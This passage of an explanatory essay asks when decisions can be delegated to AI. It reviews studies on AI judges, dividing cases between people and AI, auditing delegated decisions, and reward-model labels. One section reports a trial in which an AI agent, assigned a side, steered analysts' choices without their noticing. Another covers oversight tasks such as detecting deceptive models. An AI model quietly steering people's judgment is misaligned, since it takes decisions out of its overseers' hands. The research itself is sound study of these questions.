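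| Framing of climate articles | Skilled | 79% of pairs | 5 of 6 |
| Opinions in restaurant reviews | Crowdworkers | 86% of pairs | 5 of 6 |
| Quality of news summaries | Experts | correlation 0.74 | 0 of 6 |
| Quality of prompts | Skilled | correlation 0.41 | 2 of 6 |
| Star ratings of restaurant reviews | Crowdworkers | correlation 0.67 | 6 of 6 |
| Features of skin lesions | Skilled | correlation 0.77 | 2 of 4 |
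| Descriptions of abstract shapes | Crowdworkers | similarity 0.28 | 1 of 4 |

The models, such as GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, are now old, but the table is still useful for deciding what to delegate. No model passed on news summaries, where human agreement was fairly high, but two passed on word relations, where agreement was low. Performance also varied within tasks. On skin lesions, all the models passed on colour features but struggled with shape.

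A poor model can pass when the human answers are lopsided. The experts gave 89% of news summaries the top score for factual consistency. Mistral 7B, a small model, was the only one to give top scores at a similar rate and the only one to pass on that quality, although its scores barely correlated with the experts' over the whole dataset (0.12). Calderon and colleagues offer an adjustment that gives rare answers more weight. Showing the other models four scored examples also helped, and two of them then passed on the whole dataset.

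Calderon and colleagues prove that, for tasks with fixed categories, the best possible AI under this test always gives the majority's answer. That should worry the grant office, because an AI that caught a forgery all three caseworkers had accepted would score worse than each of them on that claim. Calderon and colleagues also warn that a researcher could make an AI look good by comparing it with weak annotators, and they ask researchers to report how much the annotators agreed with one another.

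### How newer models do

Omar and colleagues tested AI models, including some from 2026, by having each replace one annotator on a panel of three. They measured the panel's agreement (alpha) with and without the AI and allowed disagreement to grow by at most a tenth. This limit is stricter where people agree more. If the human panel's alpha is 0.90, the mixed panel's can fall only to 0.89, but if it is 0.30, the mixed panel's can fall to 0.23.

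With the best prompt for each dataset, Gemini 3.1 Pro passed on 16 of 20 datasets. GPT-5.6 Luna passed on 9 of 17 and GPT-5.6 Terra on 8 of 17, no better than Gemma 3 12B, a small open model. All the models passed on restaurant reviews, where people's alpha was 0.72. None passed on a dataset about loneliness, which had the highest human agreement (0.90). With step-by-step prompting, replacing one of the three people with the best model reduced alpha on that dataset to 0.61, a drop far too large for the stricter standard to explain the failure.

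This is direct evidence against using human agreement as a reason to delegate a task to AI. High agreement shows that people share a way of answering, but the AI may not share it.

One dataset had known answers, so Omar and colleagues could use it to check the test itself. People had sorted small photographs into categories such as cats and lorries and were right 94% of the time. Omar and colleagues tried 45 combinations of model and prompt. Eight of the nine combinations that were at least as accurate as people passed the test, and none of the 36 less accurate ones did. This is reassuring for tasks people do well, but it can't show what would happen on tasks where most people are wrong. Omar and colleagues acknowledge that every test based on human labels is limited by any bias the humans and the model share.

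### AI models that agree with one another

An office that skips the human comparison and only checks whether several AI models agree can go wrong, as Mao (2026) shows in *Historical Backtesting for Scientific Question Discovery*. Mao examined whether later astronomy papers had answered research questions written using only earlier papers. Two people and five AI models judged 90 items, choosing among outcomes such as "answered" and "partially addressed".

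The kappa between the two people was only 0.17. Each model's kappa with the professional annotator was between 0.17 and 0.26, so every model passed the usual test. The frontier models' kappa with one another was 0.60. Mao concludes that validating the judge by agreement between models would have overstated its reliability threefold, and that the categories were at fault, not the models.

Passing the test means little here because the benchmark was so low. The 0.60 is harder to interpret, because the models may have read the evidence more carefully than the people did, or they may have shared a habit, such as counting any related paper as partial progress. Mao's comparisons between question-writing systems gave the same result under three different judges, so the labels could be used to rank systems even though the absolute rates depended on the judge.

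*Human evaluators vs. LLM-as-a-Judge* (Williams, Rutunda and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger comparison, involving doctors in Rwanda. Six doctors and five AI judges scored answers that AI models and clinicians had given to community health workers' clinical questions. They rated each answer from 1 to 5 on 11 criteria. The doctors were senior, with at least three years of clinical experience, and earned about $9.17 per answer, according to *Large language models for frontline healthcare support in low-resource settings*.

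| Pairs of judges | Average kappa |
|---|---|
| Two AI models | 0.53 |
| Two doctors | 0.32 |
| An AI model and a doctor | 0.22 |

If AI models and doctors used the same criteria and differed only in how noisy they were, agreement between a model and a doctor should be about √(0.53 × 0.32) = 0.41. The observed agreement was about half that. For Mao's judges, the same calculation gives 0.32, while the observed agreement was 0.17 to 0.26. These estimates are rough because the formula is exact only for correlations, but in both studies the models seem to share something with one another that they don't share with people.

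In Rwanda, the models differed from the doctors partly in severity. GPT-5 scored much more harshly than the doctors, and Gemini 2.5 Pro much more leniently. Claude Opus 4.1 came closest to the doctors, but its expected score was almost certainly within 0.2 points of theirs on only four of the 11 criteria. Combining models into a weighted jury raised this to five. A constant difference in severity would be easy to correct, as level noise is.

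The AI judges failed more seriously on potential demographic bias. The doctors thought some answers showed it, but nearly all the AI judges gave every answer a perfect score. An office that delegated wherever its AI models agreed would have delegated this criterion first.

The doctors were a biased benchmark too. They strongly favoured answers written by other clinicians, more than any AI judge favoured answers from its own model family. Three of the AI judges, though, preferred long answers much more strongly than the doctors did. Williams and colleagues used a simple prompt with models that are now more than a generation old, and they expect that adding Rwandan guidelines and worked examples might narrow the gap. The most expensive AI judge cost about 12 cents per answer, so a longer prompt would still be affordable.

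Clearer criteria might help more than a newer model. Williams and colleagues contrast their general scale with HealthBench, an OpenAI benchmark with case-specific criteria, such as whether an answer gives the right dose. An AI judge matched doctors on all 34 HealthBench criteria tested. In *Development and Clinical Validation of an Automated LLM Judge* (2026), an AI judge and physicians used the same structured framework to sort answers to surgical patients' questions into four categories. They agreed on 93.1% of the answers, with a kappa of 0.852.

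### Comparing the quality of the work

When people often disagree with each other, an AI's agreement with them proves little, and it may be more useful to compare the quality of their work. *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best* (King and Worthington, 2026) does this for reviews of academic papers, where earlier research had found low agreement between reviewers. The study used 124 draft papers and 134 reviews by well-paid experts, and 88% of the authors who answered a survey had rated their review as high or very high quality. Claude Opus 4.8 wrote two reviews of each paper, one using the instructions the experts had received and the other using a purpose-written prompt and web search.

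GPT-5.5, a model from a different company, judged the reviews without being told who had written them. It first identified the relevant topics from each paper alone, so that the reviews couldn't influence the standard. AI judges may favour AI writing, so the researchers also rewrote the human reviews in the AI's style, checked each review's claims against the paper, and had former journal editors judge a sample. The AI reviews won by wide margins on every criterion. They cited no invented sources and made incorrect claims about a third as often as the experts.

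The editors' verdict is important because the astronomy and Rwandan studies suggest that a second AI model is not fully independent. Of two other recent comparisons, one had favoured human reviewers and the other AI, but neither used reviews written under such good conditions.

This is strong evidence that AI can write better reviews than experts who often disagree. A rule that reserved reviewing for people because they disagree would have kept the worse reviews. But the service had told reviewers to focus on helping the author rather than on whether the paper suited a particular journal, so the study compares advice, not decisions to accept or reject. King and Worthington also did not measure whether the advice led to better papers, or what would happen if journals generally switched to AI reviewers.

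### Scoring decisions against the rules

If an office has written rules, it can check an AI's decisions against those rules instead of against its staff's decisions. *Escaping the Agreement Trap* (O'Herlihy and Català, 2026) proposes this for Reddit, where moderators remove posts under site-wide rules and each community's own rules. When the rules allow either decision, a model that differs from the moderator is not necessarily wrong, but an agreement score counts the difference as a mistake.

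In their method, a second AI model audits each decision. It receives the post, the rules, earlier cases and the decision, and has to explain the reasoning and cite a rule before giving a verdict. It also checks whether the rules could support the opposite decision. The verdict has three levels:

- *Robustly defensible*: a rule clearly authorises the decision.
- *Plausibly defensible*: the rules are ambiguous but could reasonably support it.
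- *Indefensible*: no rule supports it, or the reasoning relies on something the rules don't contain.

The Defensibility Index is the share of decisions in the top two levels. The Ambiguity Index is the share where the opposite decision also had support.

On a random sample of 26,902 decisions, the model scored 45.7% on F1, a standard measure of how well its removals matched the moderators', but 92.3% on defensibility. On a sample with more contested posts, it scored 54.3% on F1 and 87.3% on defensibility. When the model left up posts that moderators had removed, the audit classified about 80% of those decisions as defensible.

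The gaps of 33 to 46.6 points are between scores that measure different things. The Defensibility Index gives credit for posts that both the model and the human moderator approved, which F1 does not, and it accepts either answer on an ambiguous post. A model that approved nearly everything might score well on the index. The audit also depends on another AI model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. O'Herlihy and Català note that an auditor built on the same underlying model as the AI moderator might justify the moderator's decisions too readily.

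In about 6% of cases, the model and the moderator agreed but the audit found no rule to support their decision. An agreement score would count this kind of shared error as a success. The researchers also audited the same 37,286 decisions under three versions of one community's rules, from brief to detailed. The more detailed rules reduced ambiguity by 10.8 points and left defensibility about the same. An office could run the same comparison to find out which of its rules need more detail before it delegates anything.

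Human moderators may have good reasons that nobody has written down, and the audit counts a model as correct even if it ignores those reasons. In the grant office, either approving or refusing the funeral claim would be defensible until the office clarifies its guidance on savings. Refusing an applicant with an eviction date and no savings would be indefensible, even if every caseworker had done it. But approving a claim with a forged tenancy agreement would be robustly defensible, because the auditor reads the same file as the caseworkers and the rules require payment.

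## Dividing cases between AI and people

An AI that makes fewer mistakes than caseworkers overall may still make more on some kinds of claim. If the office can tell which claims each side decides better, it can divide the claims between them. *The Algorithmic Automation Problem* (Raghu, Blumer and colleagues, 2019) gives a rule for doing this.

### Human error minus AI error

Suppose the office starts by giving every claim to the AI. The number of mistakes to expect is the sum of the AI's chances of error on each claim. If the office moves one claim to a caseworker, it removes the AI's chance of error on that claim and adds the caseworker's. The move helps only if the caseworker's chance is lower. So the office should rank its claims by this score:

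score = expected human error − expected AI error

The office gives the AI the claims with the highest scores. If caseworkers have time for all the claims without a positive score, the AI gets only those with a positive score. Otherwise, the office continues down the ranking, giving the AI more claims until caseworkers have time for the rest.

Agreement between caseworkers isn't in the score. If their errors are independent, agreement can reveal the first term, but it contains no information about the second. Suppose senior staff have fully investigated samples of four kinds of claim, all with a settled policy:

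| Claims | Agreement between caseworkers | Human error | AI error | Score | Who should decide |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eviction | 96% | 2% | 1% | +1 | AI |
| Home adaptations | 96% | 2% | 9% | −7 | People |
| Rent arrears | 68% | 20% | 8% | +12 | AI |
| Lost wages | 68% | 20% | 30% | −10 | People |

Caseworkers agree equally often on evictions and home adaptations, but the office should delegate only the evictions. Perhaps the AI misreads handwritten letters from occupational therapists. It should also delegate rent arrears, although caseworkers disagree on almost a third of those. With 100 claims of each kind, the possible policies compare as follows:

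| Policy | Expected mistakes in 400 claims |
|---|---|
| People decide everything | 44 |
| AI decides everything | 48 |
| AI decides where people agree | 50 |
| AI decides where people disagree | 42 |
| AI decides where the score is positive | 31 |

In this example, which uses invented figures, delegating by agreement does worse than using only people or only the AI. The agreement rule would perform well if the AI's errors were more common where people's were. ChatGPT's errors roughly followed that pattern on the common-sense sentences that Kejriwal and colleagues tested, but no model passed the replacement test on the loneliness dataset, where people agreed most.

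Delegation also frees time. Caseworkers used to read 400 claims and now read 200. With the same effort, they could read each home-adaptation claim once and have three people read each lost-wages claim. If three caseworkers are each wrong 20% of the time and their errors are independent, their majority is wrong 10.4% of the time. Expected mistakes then fall from 31 to about 21. Raghu and colleagues include this in the rule by using the human error rate at the level of effort people could give.

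### When some mistakes cost more

An organisation may regard a mistake by an AI as worse than the same mistake by a person, perhaps because it is harder to notice and correct. Raghu and colleagues allow for this by multiplying the AI's error by a number, λ (lambda). The office then delegates only where human error is more than λ times AI error. Human error is 2 times AI error for evictions and 2.5 times for rent arrears. If the office sets λ at 2.2, the evictions go back to people and the rent arrears stay with the AI, even though caseworkers agree much more about evictions.

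The division should also account for how much harm each kind of mistake does. Suppose a wrongful refusal does five times as much harm as a wrongful approval. On 100 rent-arrears claims, caseworkers wrongly approve 16 and wrongly refuse 4, while the AI wrongly refuses 8 and wrongly approves none. The harm is 16 + 4 × 5 = 36 for the caseworkers and 8 × 5 = 40 for the AI. People should then keep these claims, although they make more than twice as many mistakes.

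The office has to estimate both error rates from claims with reference answers, and it needs many such claims to show a small advantage. If caseworkers and the AI err independently, about 60 investigated rent-arrears claims would be just enough for a 12-point difference to reach statistical significance. The 1-point difference on evictions would take about 1,100. An office therefore needs the fewest reference answers to show that an AI is better on claims that people decide badly, which are often the ones they disagree on.

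### An early test on eye disease

Raghu and colleagues tried the rule on diabetic retinopathy, a potentially blinding disease that doctors diagnose from photographs of the back of the eye. Doctors were wrong on about 5.5% of photographs and an algorithm on about 4%. Dividing the photographs between them lowered the error rate to about 3.5%, so the improvement over doctors alone was about a third larger than with full automation.

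Part of the improvement came from finding the photographs that the algorithm handled badly. The algorithm made no errors on roughly 40% of all the photographs, so a hospital could delegate those no matter how high it set λ. The rest of the improvement came from the time this saved doctors, which let several of them grade each remaining photograph.

The researchers first used the algorithm's own uncertainty to find its likely mistakes. They measured uncertainty as m(1 − m), where m is the algorithm's estimate of the probability that a patient has the disease. This value is largest when m is 0.5 and smallest when m is near 0 or 1. Training separate models to predict the algorithm's errors and the doctors' errors worked better. The algorithm is now very old, but the result still shows that dividing cases between an algorithm and doctors can outperform either alone on a real task.

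The human half of the score must be predicted, because the doctors have not yet seen the photograph. In *Direct Uncertainty Prediction for Medical Second Opinions* (2019), Raghu, Blumer and colleagues trained models to predict doctors' disagreement from the photograph alone. On more than 20% of the photographs in their dataset, doctors had disagreed about whether the patient needed a specialist.

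Training a model directly on past disagreement identified high-disagreement cases slightly better than the obvious two-step method, in which a model predicts what share of doctors will give each grade and the researcher then calculates how spread out those shares are. The direct model's AUROC was 0.781, compared with 0.766 for the best two-step model. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen high-disagreement case gets a higher score than a randomly chosen case without high disagreement. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect sorting gives 1.

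The two-step method goes wrong because doctors know things that aren't in the photograph, such as the patient's history. The same could happen with grants. Suppose two equally common kinds of claim look identical on the application form, but the full file makes one an obvious approval and the other an obvious refusal. A model given only the form predicts that half of caseworkers will approve, which the two-step method treats as maximum disagreement. A model trained on disagreement itself would predict none, because caseworkers never disagree about these claims.

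Such a forecast helps decide who needs a second opinion. It is less useful for deciding what to delegate, because it predicts how much doctors will disagree, not whether the algorithm will be right. The doctors were unanimous about one photograph in a pair from the paper and widely split on the other. When doctors later discussed both, they concluded that neither patient had the disease.

### A recent test with weaker results

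*Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026) reports a much broader test, with 3,957 items from eight datasets on overseeing AI systems. The tasks included judging whether an AI agent's plan is unsafe and whether a model is being deceptive. Three online workers answered each item. Their most common answer was right on 62.5% of items, and the AI model Sonnet was right on 65.3%.

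The committee and the AI made different mistakes. The AI was right on 65.3% of items, and the committee was right on another 12.7% that the AI got wrong, so always choosing the right one would have scored 78.0%. People also complemented an AI better than another AI did, since errors had a correlation of 0.41 between people and models and 0.60 between Sonnet and Gemini.

Shi and colleagues could not find a reliable way to get those extra points. They tried choosing between the answers using signals such as the model's stated confidence, the raters' confidence and how often the model repeated its answer. Across 260 combinations of dataset, signal and other settings, the results averaged 0.3 points below the better single source, even though the researchers counted only the selection rule that did best on the test items for each combination.

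Human agreement was a weak guide to which answers were correct, with an AUROC of 0.64. This means that a randomly chosen item the committee got right had higher agreement than a randomly chosen item it got wrong 64% of the time, counting ties as half. This would happen, for example, if the three raters were unanimous on 60% of the items they got right and 32% of those they got wrong. With committees that are right 62.5% of the time, about a quarter of the unanimous answers would be wrong. The AI models' stated confidence was a slightly better guide, with an AUROC of 0.73 for Sonnet and 0.68 for Gemini.

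These tasks were unusually hard, since the researchers looked for datasets on which a screening model scored below 70%. Three raters also give only a crude measure of agreement. And the researchers fitted most of their selection rules to several datasets at once, whereas the eye-disease team had many examples of a single task. A grant office with thousands of old claims is more like the eye-disease team. But it would need to show that its own sorting method works, because people and AI may make different mistakes without anyone being able to predict them.

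### Where another human opinion adds something

An office could also split the work within a claim. *When Should Humans Step In?* considers an AI that has already assessed every part of a case, and asks which parts a person should assess as well. Tan, Sagan and colleagues (2026), in *When Should Humans Step In?*, show that if the parts combine by simple addition, then for a single part:

value of asking a person = relevance² × unpredicted variation

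Unpredicted variation is how much people's assessments vary from case to case in ways that the AI's assessments don't predict. Relevance is how strongly that variation affects the outcome.

The value of asking a person depends on how much information their rating adds to the AI's, not on the size of the gap between the two. Suppose the AI always rates a household's urgency three points lower than caseworkers do. They disagree about every claim, but the office can correct the AI's ratings by adding three points, without asking a caseworker. If the AI instead gives almost every household 5 out of 10, while caseworkers' ratings run from 1 to 9, the average gap may be smaller, but a caseworker's rating adds a great deal of information.

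Tan and colleagues tested this on 3,408 papers submitted to a machine-learning conference. They divided each review into ten aspects and predicted the paper's average score on a ten-point scale. The typical error was 0.475 points with GPT-5-mini's assessments of all ten aspects and human assessments of three (the evidence for the paper's claims, its originality and its significance), compared with 0.481 points with human assessments of all ten and no AI. Choosing two aspects for human assessment by the largest expected gap between AI and human gave errors 0.08 to 0.14 points higher than choosing two by the formula.

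The disagreement in this test is between an AI and people, not among people, but similar reasoning applies. Caseworkers may disagree about how tidy an application is, but the award doesn't depend on tidiness. If they disagree because they are careless, asking another caseworker adds mostly noise. For disagreement to help the office choose which cases to ask caseworkers about, it must reflect something relevant that the AI has missed.

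The accuracy figures are probably too high, because an AI model extracted the "human assessments" from written reviews and the researchers then used them to predict the same reviewers' scores. But when they used one reviewer's text to predict the other reviewers' scores, adding the human assessments of two aspects still closed 86 to 94% of the gap between using the AI alone and adding all ten. A fixed list of the same three aspects also did as well as the formula, so an office may need only a short list of questions for its caseworkers.

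The formula never picked ethics as an aspect for people to assess, because fewer than 4% of the reviews mentioned it. An aspect that rarely comes up varies little, even if it is important when it does. Tan and colleagues recommend that the organisation always have a person assess such aspects. Doing this took one extra question and barely changed accuracy. A grant office might do the same for signs that an applicant is fleeing violence.

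### Cases with no settled answer

Error rates can't be calculated without a right answer, and the funeral claims won't have one until somebody decides whether savings for a funeral count. Until then, the score is undefined for those claims, however many caseworkers the office asks. The decision belongs to those who have authority over the fund and must answer for how the office spends it, such as a board or an elected council, preferably after they hear from applicants. Caseworkers have useful experience, but a majority of six out of ten doesn't give them that authority, and the AI's developer doesn't have it either.

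Until there is a policy, the office can consider which mistakes it could undo. It can reverse a refusal next week if the eviction is a month away, but that would be too late if the eviction is tomorrow. It probably can't recover a grant once the landlord has the money, though the loss is at most £2,000. It might therefore let the AI approve funeral claims but send every proposed refusal to a person. This arrangement favours paying, so the board should choose it knowingly.

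A right of appeal helps only if applicants know about it, have time to use it and get a fresh decision from somebody else. Even then, the office would learn about only some of its mistakes from appeals, because nobody appeals against a grant they shouldn't have received, and people in crisis may not contest a refusal.

Tan and colleagues go further and say that in consequential matters a qualified person should always make the final decision, with the power to override the AI or order a full review. That would rule out delegation in the sense used here. This is reasonable for funeral claims, but it would lead to more wrong decisions on eviction claims if the caseworkers err twice as often as the AI.

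People don't agree well about when an AI should ask before acting. For *DelegationBench* (Pochampally, 2026), three computer-science students judged 156 short scenarios in which an AI agent was about to do something for a user, such as deleting a file or editing a calendar. They chose whether it should act, ask permission, ask for a missing fact or refuse. All three agreed on 79 scenarios. Krippendorff's alpha was 0.543 for whether the agent should act at all and 0.437 for the choice among all four options. Three students are a narrow panel, but their moderate agreement means that an office can't assume people share a view on when an AI should ask.

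Many of the scenarios came in pairs meant to differ in only one feature. In one pair, the agent either moves a generated thumbnail to the trash, where the user can restore it for 30 days, or deletes it permanently. Depending on the model, AI models chose to act 17 to 63 percentage points less often when the action was irreversible, and 0 to 65 points less often when the stakes were higher. These figures are rough because a review found that 13 of the 24 pairs about stakes and reversibility also differed in some other way.

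Agreement with the students was a poor test of whether a model responded to such features. After seeing the scenarios, Pochampally wrote a keyword rule that called for asking permission if the text contained certain risky words. The rule matched the students' majority on 69.1% of scenarios, a higher rate than eight of the ten models, but its output changed in only 9 of the 48 pairs. The models asked permission less often when they had to carry out the task than when they only judged a proposed action. For one model, the rate fell from 47.5% to 4.2%.

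Written rules helped a lot. When a policy stated explicitly what the agent could do, the three models tested on it complied at least 97% of the time. The office should therefore tell an AI exactly which claims to pass to a person, then test the AI on live claims instead of asking it what it would do.

### Keeping a person in charge

If the office gives the funeral claims to caseworkers but lets them use an AI adviser, the caseworkers may not be making the judgment themselves. Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts' judgment calls* (2026) notes that organisations usually assume an expert working with an AI agent still makes the important choices. Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin tested this assumption in a randomised trial with 50 professional analysts (*Who's Aligned to Whom?*).

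The analysts used an AI coding agent to estimate whether an advice programme had helped a fictional farming cooperative, and then recommended extending or ending it. They had to make four analytical decisions, each with two defensible options. *AI advice and expert judgment* (Turner, 2026) gives the example of measuring output per hectare or per unit of money spent. For each analyst and each decision, a coin flip determined which option the agent would favour. The agent argued honestly for that option, and the analysts didn't know it had been assigned a side.

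Participants chose the side the agent favored 86% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance. When explaining their choices afterwards, 77% repeated the agent's arguments, but only 15% mentioned the agent. More than half considered the final recommendation more their own than the agent's. The side the agent favored on the recommendation itself had a smaller effect of 17 percentage points, which was not statistically significant (p = 0.069). But in an exploratory analysis, the sides it favored on the four earlier decisions predicted 82% of the recommendations, compared with 61% for always guessing the more common recommendation.

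Many of the analysts may not have formed an opinion before the agent gave its own. According to KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026), a German account of the trial, the agent stated its view first on 77% of decisions. But when analysts had already taken a side and the agent objected, 60% switched. The researchers had told the agent to argue for one side, and the analysts were new to farming, so the effect may be smaller for caseworkers who know their subject and use an ordinary AI adviser.

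Following the agent was reasonable, since both options were defensible and the agent's help was valuable in other ways. The Chinese technology site IT之家, in *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026), reports that 55% of analyses done without AI had serious flaws in method or code, compared with 6% of those done with it. However, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work*, found that among 20 professionals who used an AI agent for a data-science test, those who delegated more to it finished more of the test but were more likely to produce invalid solutions.

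The trial implies that using AI can make analysts agree more often without making their choices more correct, which is a problem for any rule based on agreement. Suppose analysts working alone would split evenly on a decision, so two of them match half the time. If both use agents that favor the same option, and each independently follows the agent 86% of the time, they match 0.86² + 0.14² = 76% of the time. KIberblick reports that an agent with no assigned side chose the same five options in 91% of runs, so in ordinary use the analysts' agents would probably favor the same option.

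If caseworkers all used the same AI adviser on funeral claims, their agreement could rise above 47%. The office might then conclude that the claims had become clear enough to delegate, even though the caseworkers had in effect already let the adviser decide them.

AI advice can also make people less likely to catch the AI's errors. In Shi and colleagues' tests, raters working alone were right on 36.7% of the items that Sonnet got wrong. When Sonnet suggested up to three possible answers, that fell to 20.6%. In a different method, Gemini broke the task into parts and filled in most of the answers. Raters using it were right on 21.8% of the items that Gemini got wrong, compared with 36.2% for raters working alone. Overall accuracy changed little (62.5% alone, 61.7% and 64.5% with the two kinds of help), because raters did better where the AI was right. The researchers didn't assign raters to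 these conditions at random, so the advice may not explain the whole change.

Tan and colleagues recommend asking for the human judgment before showing the AI's reasoning. A caseworker could record a decision on the funeral claim, then read the AI's reasoning and explain any change. This loses most of the time the AI would save, so the office should do it only for claims where it really wants a person's judgment. For the rest, delegating openly may be more honest than having caseworkers sign decisions that an AI has made.

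### Checking delegated decisions

Once the AI decides eviction claims alone, no caseworker sees them, so the office will find few mistakes unless it checks. The basic check is to review a random sample of the AI's decisions. If the AI's true error rate is p, the chance of finding no errors in n claims is (1 − p)ⁿ. For 150 claims, that chance falls to 5% when p is about 2%. So if the office reviews 150 random decisions and finds no errors, it can say with 95% confidence that the error rate is below about 2%.

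If the office finds no errors in n claims, the limit is approximately 3/n. To get below 1%, the office needs 300 claims without an error, and to get below 0.1% it needs about 3,000. If it finds one error in 150, the limit rises to about 3.1%.

The limit covers only errors that the check can detect. If checkers notice half of the AI's mistakes, 150 clean checks put the true error rate below about 4%, rather than 2%. Clean checks give no information about forgeries that neither the AI nor the checkers can recognise, so some of the sample still needs a full investigation.

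Checkers should decide each claim without seeing the AI's decision, or they may follow it as the analysts did. Senior staff then need to investigate the differences before the office counts any as AI errors, because the checker may be wrong instead. On rent-arrears claims, where caseworkers err 20% of the time and the AI 8%, a blind checker would differ from the AI on about 25% of claims if their errors were independent, and the checker would be wrong in about three-quarters of those.

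Using a second AI as the checker is cheaper but may add little. Yang, Liwang and colleagues (2026) prove in *JABER* that when reviewers share a bias, a system that treats each approval as independent evidence can become almost certain of a wrong label. This could happen if every reviewing model accepted the same forgery. Their method tracks the possibility of shared bias and determines when to stop repeating a check and get a new judgment instead. In simulations where repeated checks were unreliable, it reduced the combined cost of errors and checking by only about 5% compared with a simpler method.

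Each kind of claim needs its own sample, because a sample drawn from all delegated claims can miss a problem in one kind. If home-adaptation claims make up a tenth of the total and the AI gets 9% of them wrong, a general sample of 150 will contain about 15 of them, and there is a 24% chance that none of those will show an error. Tan and colleagues also recommend comparing error rates between groups of people, since the average error rate can be low even when the AI makes frequent mistakes about one group, such as applicants who write in poor English.

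The office has to repeat the audit because the claims, the rules and the AI will change. Four quarterly samples of 150 with no errors put the error rate below about 0.5%, but only if nothing important changed during the year. If the developer replaces the model in June, the checks from before June don't measure the new model's error rate.

The office also needs to decide in advance what would make it take claims back from the AI. An AI that gets 1% of eviction claims wrong, half the caseworkers' rate, has a 78% chance of making at least one mistake in 150 checked claims. If the office ended delegation at the first error, it would usually return those claims to caseworkers who make twice as many errors.

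## Weighting disputed preference labels

An office can send a disputed claim back to a caseworker, but a developer who trains a language model on disputed labels has to represent each disagreement as a number. Suppose three of five raters prefer a short condolence message (A) and the other two prefer a long one (B). The developer must decide how much higher the reward model should score A than B, if at all.

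### The Bradley-Terry model

Most reward models use a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. The model gives each response a score and converts the gap between two scores into a probability:

probability that a rater prefers A = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

A gap of 0 means 50%, a gap of 1 means 73% and a gap of 2 means 88%. Only the gap matters, so adding ten points to both scores changes nothing. Training then adjusts the scores to reduce the loss on each label:

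loss = −log(probability the model gave to the response the rater chose)

With natural logarithms, the loss is 0.69 when the gap is 0, whichever message the rater chose. When the gap is 2 in favour of A, the loss is 0.13 for a label favouring A and 2.13 for a label favouring B.

The slope of this loss is how strongly one label pulls on the gap. For a label that favours A, the pull is 1 minus the probability the model already gives to A. It shrinks as the gap grows, from 0.50 at a gap of 0 to 0.12 at a gap of 2, but it never reaches zero, so a label that records only the winner keeps widening the gap however large it already is.

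### Five treatments of a disputed pair

| Treatment | Target after a 4–1 vote | Target after a 3–2 vote |
|---|---|---|
| Majority label | No limit | No limit |
| Discard the pair | None | None |
| Majority label with a lower weight | No limit, approached more slowly | No limit, approached more slowly |
| Soft label | Gap of 1.39 | Gap of 0.41 |
| Model the spread | Average gap of 0.84 combined standard deviations | Average gap of 0.25 combined standard deviations |

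With a *majority label*, the developer records A as the winner and trains as though all five raters had chosen it. Some pairs have no majority. In MultiPref, two crowdworkers and two experts judged each pair, and *Whose Gold?* (2026) reports that the two experts disagreed 50.1% of the time. The experts' majority label therefore depends on how the developer breaks ties for about half the pairs.

*Discarding.* Zhang and colleagues note that the public release of HelpSteer2 leaves out the samples with high disagreement. This avoids training the model to be falsely certain about those pairs, but the model will still have to score similar pairs later, using what it learned from the rest. If raters agree that factual answers should be long, the model may favor long condolence messages too. Discarding also loses a lot of data, since it would remove 39% of MultiPref.

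The developer can keep the majority label but lower its weight by multiplying its loss by, say, 0.2. This also multiplies the pull by 0.2, so the gap still widens, but more slowly.

*Soft label.* The developer records that a share p of raters chose A, and the loss becomes:

loss = −p × log(probability of A) − (1 − p) × log(probability of B)

The pull is now p minus the model's probability for A, so it disappears when the two are equal. Solving for the gap gives log(p / (1 − p)), which is 1.39 for 80% and 0.41 for 60%. Beyond that point the label pulls the gap back in. For the 3–2 vote, the three labels compare as follows:

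| Current gap | Pull of majority label | Pull of majority label, weight 0.2 | Pull of 60% soft label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | +0.50 | +0.10 | +0.10 |
| 0.41 | +0.40 | +0.08 | 0 |
| 1 | +0.27 | +0.05 | −0.13 |
| 2 | +0.12 | +0.02 | −0.28 |

The last two columns start out equal, and in a short training run, lowering the weight has nearly the same effect as softening the label. But with the lower weight, the final gap depends on when training stops and on the other training pairs, not on how the five raters voted.

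A reward model can represent disagreement by giving each response a standard deviation as well as an average score. The probability that a rater prefers response A to response B then depends on the gap between their averages divided by their combined standard deviation (the square root of the sum of their variances). If 60% of raters prefer A, the averages could differ by 0.25 with a combined standard deviation of 1, or by 2.5 with a combined standard deviation of 10. In the first case, most people find the responses about equally good, while in the second they feel strongly in opposite directions. Training on a soft label gives the same score gap, 0.41, in both cases.

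The votes on one pair aren't enough to distinguish those cases. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026) prove in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* that even a full set of comparisons leaves the overall scale undetermined, because doubling every average and every standard deviation leaves the predicted votes unchanged. They add two labels per response, called "anchors", which record whether its quality passes a low bar and a high bar. If a response passes a bar at −1 with 84% probability and a bar at +1 with 16%, its average must be 0 and its standard deviation 1. If the probabilities are 69% and 31%, the average is still 0 but the standard deviation is 2.

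### Why the targets are hard to hit

The targets in the table apply to one pair by itself. A real reward model scores thousands of pairs with shared parameters, so it can match the vote on each pair only if it can predict from the text which pairs people will dispute.

Zhang and colleagues found that ordinary reward models are poor at telling disputed pairs from agreed ones. They trained some models on majority labels and others on every rater's label as a separate example. The second method is equivalent to using soft labels. If three raters prefer A and two prefer B, for example, the five losses add up to five times the loss for a soft label of 0.6 for A. This method made the models less confident, lowering the average probability for the response the model preferred from 0.79 to 0.67 on MultiPref pairs with high agreement. But even these models favoured one response on disputed pairs about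 as strongly as on agreed ones. Skywork, a large reward model that its developers had trained separately, gave its preferred response a probability of 0.84 on agreed pairs and 0.76 on pairs that most raters had called ties.

Zhang and colleagues trained models to predict a distribution of scores. These models distinguished disputed pairs from agreed ones better than standard reward models did, with an AUROC 0.16 higher.

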